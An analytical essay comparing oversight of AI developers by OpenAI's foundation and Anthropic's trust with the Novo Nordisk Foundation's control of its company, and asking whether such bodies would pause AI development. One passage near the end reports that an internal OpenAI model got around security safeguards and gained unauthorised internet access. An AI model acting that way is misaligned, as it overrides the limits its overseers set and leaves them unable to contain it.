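The OpenAI Foundation has both appointment power and a veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI also promised California that a contract would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Hedley counted the committee's power to halt releases as another redeeming feature.

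The committee's power to stop a training run is less clear. Its remit covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and training is part of development, so it could argue that a dangerous run needs its approval. OpenAI could reply that the conditions mention halting only releases, and that the words "up to and including" make that the committee's strongest measure. This matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it.

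The OpenAI Foundation must also give written approval before the company changes its mission, sells material assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, creates new shares that can vote for directors. These rights protect its control but would not help it stop a particular model. They resemble the Novo Nordisk Foundation's ability to block changes to Novo Nordisk's articles.

The stock held by Anthropic's Trust carries the power to elect and remove directors but otherwise has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to the company's filing. Popular AI notes that, under the filing, the trustees explicitly have no authority over daily management or setting strategy.

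Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a more powerful Trust that can block important company decisions. This may refer to rights in the earlier charter that loops describes. That charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the Trust could intervene through its directors. It also let the Trust veto the conversion of its own stock into ordinary shares. Neither the notice requirement nor the veto would let the trustees themselves forbid a training run or a release.

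The article appeared on 22 October, four days before Anthropic made its filing public. The filing's narrower description is probably more reliable, because a company can be liable for errors in such a filing.

When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) called it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In an announcement about another trustee, Anthropic said that the Trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. Such a check can be effective only if the directors act on the trustees' concerns.

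If OpenAI planned to release a model next week and the committee above it thought the model was dangerous, the committee could order the company to wait. In the same situation, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the board. The directors they elect could outvote the other three if all four of the trustees' seats were filled and those directors agreed with them. If those directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them before the release. They could do this without other shareholders' votes, because the Trust holds all of the stock that elects those directors.

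An owner with the Novo Nordisk Foundation's powers would act more slowly, since it would have to call a shareholders' meeting with at least three weeks' notice. But a threat may be enough, because Novo Nordisk's board agreed to replace Jørgensen within days of the Foundation's request, without any vote.

### Financial interest

The Novo Nordisk Foundation loses a great deal on paper when Novo Nordisk's share price falls, but Anthropic's Trust has no such exposure to Anthropic's share price, because the Trust's stock has no economic rights and the trustees hold no equity. The trustees therefore have no financial reason to demand faster growth or resist a costly delay.

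Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from the Trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If the trustees ran that fund, the money they could give away would depend on Anthropic's share price, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's wealth depends on Novo Nordisk's.

Trustees can still have a personal interest in good relations with the company, because a ban on holding shares does not stop them from later taking a job there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but other trustees now know that such a move is possible.

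The OpenAI Foundation's financial position is closer to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. It has a large stake in the business, and the attorneys general examined whether the restructuring treated it fairly financially. The memorandum describes the OpenAI Foundation as potentially one of the largest non-profits in the world. The more the company is worth, the more the foundation can spend on charity, so a long halt to releases could greatly reduce that spending. The safety committee is not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, but somebody could argue that money for grants serves the mission.

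### Information and staff

The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has the right to observe the company's board, much as Sørensen did at Novo Nordisk before he became its chair. Zico Kolter, who held the post at the time of the restructuring, may attend every meeting of the board and its committees and must receive whatever the directors receive.

OpenAI's company must also provide the non-profit, for free, with the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides. This right is valuable because the non-profit has to judge whether a model is dangerous, and hardly anyone outside the company could test it as thoroughly as the company's own staff. But those staff would still be employed by the company while they helped the non-profit.

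At Anthropic, the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society, and under the earlier charter they received advance notice of some actions. They also have directors on the company's board, and in October its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold Trust seats, according to loops. The trustees can speak publicly too. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust.

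The trustees may need expert help to use this information. In late October one seat was vacant, and the trustees were Bernanke; Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

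Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that its trustees bring knowledge of many fields. But none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, so Mowshowitz has a point, though a former central banker may well be better than a computer scientist at standing up to a powerful institution. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair had run a drugmaker, so he could judge for himself that one was falling behind.

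### Who can overrule them

Nobody outside the Novo Nordisk Foundation can overrule its ordinary decisions as an owner, and it can change its purposes only if its whole board and the Danish authorities agree. Anthropic's Trust is less secure. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote only on limited matters.

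In early October, loops had found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and supposed that the agreement governing the Trust contained such a provision. This does not contradict Mowshowitz, because Anthropic did not plan to create the founders' and employees' special shares until just before the offering.

Anthropic said in the filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Trust's stock passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules. A good argument for some kind of override is that five people who elect one another could make a serious mistake, and no one else could vote them out.

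The Trust is supposed to help supervise the people who run Anthropic, but some of them are founders who can take part in overruling it. A Danish equivalent would be to let Jørgensen and his staff vote to cancel the Foundation's control of Novo Nordisk. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, but many would also have money at stake.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company while their special share lasts, and the Trust to take over once enough of them leave. If he is right, the Trust is weakest now and would later become more like the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

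At OpenAI, the non-profit's own board decides whether to give up the special shares that carry its control. The non-profit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto over these changes, but Obsolete reported that both states reserved the right to go to court. OpenAI cannot unilaterally end its agreement with California.

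This gives outsiders more to enforce than the Novo Nordisk Foundation's vague duty to provide a "stable basis". A court could tell much more easily whether OpenAI had taken away its safety committee's power to halt a release. It would be harder to prove that the committee should have used that power.

### Unpublished terms

The Novo Nordisk Foundation publishes its articles, its governance principles and the exceptions it has made for Sørensen. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which governs the Trust and may say who can dissolve it. The Voting Agreement was also private, and loops thought it might require the Trust to choose directors in particular ways.

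Anthropic's public filing of 26 October included 33 exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so earlier complaints about secrecy may be partly out of date. Anyone assessing the Trust's independence would need to check the trust agreement for the exact majority required to overrule the Trust, and the Voting Agreement for limits on whom it may appoint.

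OpenAI had to give California's attorney general the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right, along with any material amendments, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish either. The contract's wording could settle whether the approval right covers training runs as well as releases.

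## Whether a trust would stop AI development when rivals are ahead

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control to make a company compete harder, and one might expect the bodies above AI developers to do the same. The argument would run as follows:

1. A foundation that controlled a company intervened when the company fell behind its main rival, and it pushed for faster change.
2. Trusts and foundations above AI developers will face similar pressure when their companies fall behind.
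3. Such bodies respond to similar pressure in similar ways.
4. They will therefore press their companies to move faster, or at least will not stop them.

The events of 2025 support the opening premise, but the conclusion predicts both that trustees would press for speed and that they would not stop development, and the second prediction is much easier to believe. Pressing for speed requires trustees to form a view, confront the directors and perhaps replace them, while letting development continue requires no action. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses a new model's risks, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead. Trustees who are divided, poorly informed or unsure therefore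 have the same effect as trustees who want speed. The prediction that trustees won't stop development would be plausible even if the Novo case had never happened.

### Whether AI trusts face the same pressure

Anyone could see Novo Nordisk's decline in its prescription figures and share price. An AI trust can see just as easily that its company is losing customers, but no published figures show how many disasters a pause would prevent. Trustees have to judge the danger from tests, most of which the company's own staff run. They are likely to notice commercial decline before danger, which supports the argument that a trust would be unlikely to stop development when rivals are ahead.

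The financial pressure varies between developers. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of its company, close to Novo Holdings' 28% of Novo Nordisk. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the foundation's settlement with the attorneys general was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, so the argument about financial pressure hardly applies to them.

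Trustees with no money at stake may still want their company to lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract good recruits and other companies then copy those practices. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but still works to some extent for a company that is behind. A trustee who accepts this theory will expect the company to lose influence over safety if it loses market position.

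Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the bargain in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can also run a "race to the top" on safety, and that this draws competitors into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in others copying them. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

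Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives another reason to keep developing AI. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

Novo Nordisk's owner could not use competition as an excuse to keep selling a harmful drug, because withdrawing it would protect the company's patients from that drug whatever Lilly did. If an AI developer holds back a dangerous model, however, a rival may release a similar one a few months later. How much the rival's release matters depends on the danger. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon can use whichever model is available, so one company's restraint achieves little once a rival's model is just as helpful. But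 if the fear is that a company will lose control of its own model, holding that model back removes that risk, even if rivals go on taking similar risks. Trustees could reasonably accept that competition weakens the case for holding back a model that might be misused, and still reject that argument for a model the company might lose control of.

The pressure on an AI trust may therefore be harder to resist than the pressure on the Foundation, because it comes with a moral argument for developing AI faster.

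### Whether a trust would respond as the Foundation did

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a trust under similar pressure would behave as the Foundation did. The Foundation's articles list support for the business before charity, so it was doing roughly what it exists to do when it intervened.

The Novo Nordisk foundation's intervention does little to show whether controlling bodies follow their purposes or push their companies to compete whatever those purposes are. The foundation is meant to support a drug business, so both hypotheses predict that it would act when that business was losing.

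Suppose someone starts by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance. They think the Foundation was 80% likely to intervene if such bodies always favour competition, and 60% likely if they follow their purposes. Once they learn that it did intervene, the probability that such bodies always favour competition should rise to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

The numbers are invented, but any pair this close together produces a small change. We would learn far more from a case where the owner's purpose clearly conflicted with the company's commercial interest. Such cases may be harder to find, because news outlets rarely report that a foundation quietly talked its company out of a risky product.

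A trust over an AI developer does not have to put the business first, but Anthropic's Trust is not purely a safety body. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, and says its purpose is the same as the company's. The trustees can therefore favour a pause but do not have to.

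Much then depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and he thought this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company when they choose new members.

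The Foundation's willingness to set aside its own rules is a better reason for pessimism than its commercial aims. It suspended three of its eight governance principles so that Sørensen could chair Novo Nordisk, although nothing in its purposes required it to. A safety trust might also set aside its own promises in an emergency, and a close race between AI developers would create many emergencies.

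But the case also shows that a body without owners can act forcefully. The Foundation brought about a change of chief executive and replaced most of the board in 26 weeks, although the directors disagreed with it and several large investors were unhappy. It could have used the same votes to slow the company down.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known attempt by overseers to remove an AI company's chief executive failed, unlike the one by Novo Nordisk's foundation. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return, after what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

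An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the dismissal, though the details remain in dispute. So although people sometimes treat the dismissal as a failed attempt to slow AI down, it is better evidence about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than about whether it can pause AI development.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, and it had offered Altman a job. If those employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, and Microsoft would have gained much of OpenAI's expertise.

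Novo Nordisk was far less exposed to staff departures, because its patents, factories and drug approvals would have stayed with the company whoever left. Its staff also did not revolt over Jørgensen's removal.

Investors also had less influence at Novo Nordisk than at OpenAI. Novo Nordisk's minority shareholders could not outvote Novo Holdings, and the company earned enough that it did not need more money from them. OpenAI's investors could not vote out the non-profit's board either, but the company needed their money and Microsoft's computers to keep operating. Novo Nordisk's shareholders and the Foundation also both wanted higher sales. Even the shareholders who objected to Sørensen holding two jobs did not want the company to compete less.

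The Foundation had also prepared better than OpenAI's board. It gave reasons that anyone could compare with published sales figures, and it let Jørgensen stay until his successor was ready. OpenAI's board gave one vague reason and acted without warning. If it had offered clearer evidence and a successor the staff respected, it might not have had to reverse its decision.

The staff's reaction probably explains most of the difference, because without it Microsoft would have had nobody to hire and the investors would have had less leverage. But the two cases differ too much to show how much the aim of an intervention matters. Nobody knows how Novo Nordisk's employees would have reacted if the Foundation had removed Jørgensen for selling too many drugs.

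### A pause by the Novo route

Suppose a trust has powers like those of Anthropic's trust. It can elect four of the company's seven directors but cannot veto a training run. A rival is two months ahead, and the company is about to train a model the trustees consider too dangerous. They want a six-month pause and decide to copy the Foundation.

The trustees would begin by asking for an observer's seat on the board, and would probably get one. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, already observes the company's board without a vote. But an observer might hear about decisions late. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report on the models' risks before sending it to the board and the Trust.

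The trustees then talk privately to the directors and the chief executive. Jørgensen's removal shows that private pressure can work quickly, but it would work best on a chief executive who already shared the concern. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A chief executive who disagreed would point to the rival two months ahead and might offer a shorter delay. The trustees would probably get a delay of weeks rather than six months.

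If the directors hold out for more, they have to consider whether the trustees would replace them. Novo Nordisk's directors knew that nobody could overrule the Foundation. A director at a company like Anthropic could defy the trustees and hope that the founders and employees would overrule them. But a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals would be embarrassed to overrule its safety trustees in public. The trustees' threat would therefore have some influence on directors, but less than the Foundation's did.

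Electing a new board would be legally simple, but the trustees would have trouble finding four people willing to order a pause and accept the consequences. The Foundation could offer seats at a famous company and had months to prepare, yet it still lost a candidate the night before the election. Even with four such directors on a board of seven, the pause would lose by four votes to three if one of them changed sides.

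Those directors would at least have some legal protection. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have had a duty to sell even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being obliged to sell in that situation. The same reasoning would help a board defend a costly pause, although shareholders could still argue that it had weighed their interests against the public benefit badly.

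The plan is most likely to fail if the new board has to dismiss the chief executive. If the founders control the other three seats, as they do at Anthropic, a founder dismissed as chief executive could stay on the board and keep opposing the pause. Researchers could follow him out of the company or join the rival, and if enough did, the pause would speed up the rival the trustees were worried about.

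The staff might also take the trustees' side. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in September, Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter in support of more coordination on the pace of AI. This suggests that a pause would not meet the near-unanimous opposition that OpenAI's board faced, although signing the letter didn't commit anyone to slowing down alone.

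Even a successful campaign could take too long. Amodei estimates that the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, so if the trustees took as long as the Foundation did, the company might already have trained the model. The trustees would have to skip most of the persuasion and have their candidates ready beforehand.

Trustees who won a fight to pause development would also have to keep defending the pause afterwards. The Foundation chose leaders who wanted to sell more drugs, and every good quarter strengthened their position. But if directors had ordered a pause, each new release by a rival would give their critics another reason to end it.

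### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That promise might have made such a campaign unnecessary, but Anthropic dropped it in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor also reported his reasoning about competitors "blazing ahead".

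Anthropic would still delay in some circumstances. The table lists its February commitments for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

| Situation | Would Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
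| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is ahead and has weak safeguards | No |

The last row follows from the lack of any commitment for that situation. This situation would also put a trust under the most pressure, and is the closest to Novo Nordisk's in 2025.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause in a footnote, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, points out. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the policy's second version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

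Williams and Freund still worried about the change, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to high risk while justifying the release would attract less attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust, because the company had gone back on earlier commitments.

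Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that making such specific commitments had been a mistake, partly because they gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund found much of this convincing and became more positive about the new version. They preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep.

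Anthropic's change uncomfortably resembles the Foundation's treatment of its governance principles. Each organisation wrote a rule for itself and later removed or suspended it, citing competition. The Foundation waited until it had a crisis, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

The Trust had a small formal role in the change. Under the policy, the board approves amendments "in consultation with" the Trust, and Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. The trustees were therefore probably consulted, but did not have to agree. None is known to have objected publicly. They may have thought the new policy better, as Williams and Freund did on balance, or objected privately and been overruled.

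Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report that justifies going ahead. But if a major part of the justification is that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Trustees who did not accept that argument could refuse.

This comes close to a veto, but it has large gaps. The policy does not specify what happens to a model already in use if the trustees refuse. The reports appear only every three to six months, and Anthropic can start using a model internally between them. The executives who write the justification can also partly control how much it appears to rely on competitors. Since the rule is part of a voluntary policy, the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

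### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values, and to protect it better against theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

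The company made other sacrifices too. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like to extend the wait to perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

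The delay shows that a developer can hold back despite competition. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI. The delay proved him too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would slow down, though it lasted only six weeks.

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining doesn't show that a trust can restrain a developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing "We recently decided", but the quoted passage does not identify who made the decision. The trustees may have asked for the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also postponed training its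 most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Anthropic dropped its promise in February and delayed training in November under the same kind of trust, so having a trust cannot explain both decisions. The chief executive's change of mind explains more. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that events over the previous few months had convinced him AI companies must slow down. A trust would matter most if the chief executive had not changed his mind.

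Anthropic was also not behind its rivals when it delayed. Lotz describes it as at the forefront of AI development, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if it fell behind, as Novo Nordisk did.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. Shareholders may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay, or they may have been reacting to something else, since rumours about the company's work on breaking encryption had circulated all weekend. One morning's trading is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that trustees who ask for a short delay need not expect the share price to collapse.

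A long or repeated delay would be a harder test. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wanted investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation as a listed company. When Novo Nordisk repeatedly missed its targets in 2025, its owner demanded that it move faster.

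Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, wanted something firmer than decisions by individual companies. He told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Such a law would make it easier for trustees to ask for a pause, because American rivals would be under the same limits and would not gain an advantage. It would not cover Chinese developers, but Amodei puts them up to 6 to 12 months behind, which leaves room for a delay of weeks and perhaps several months.
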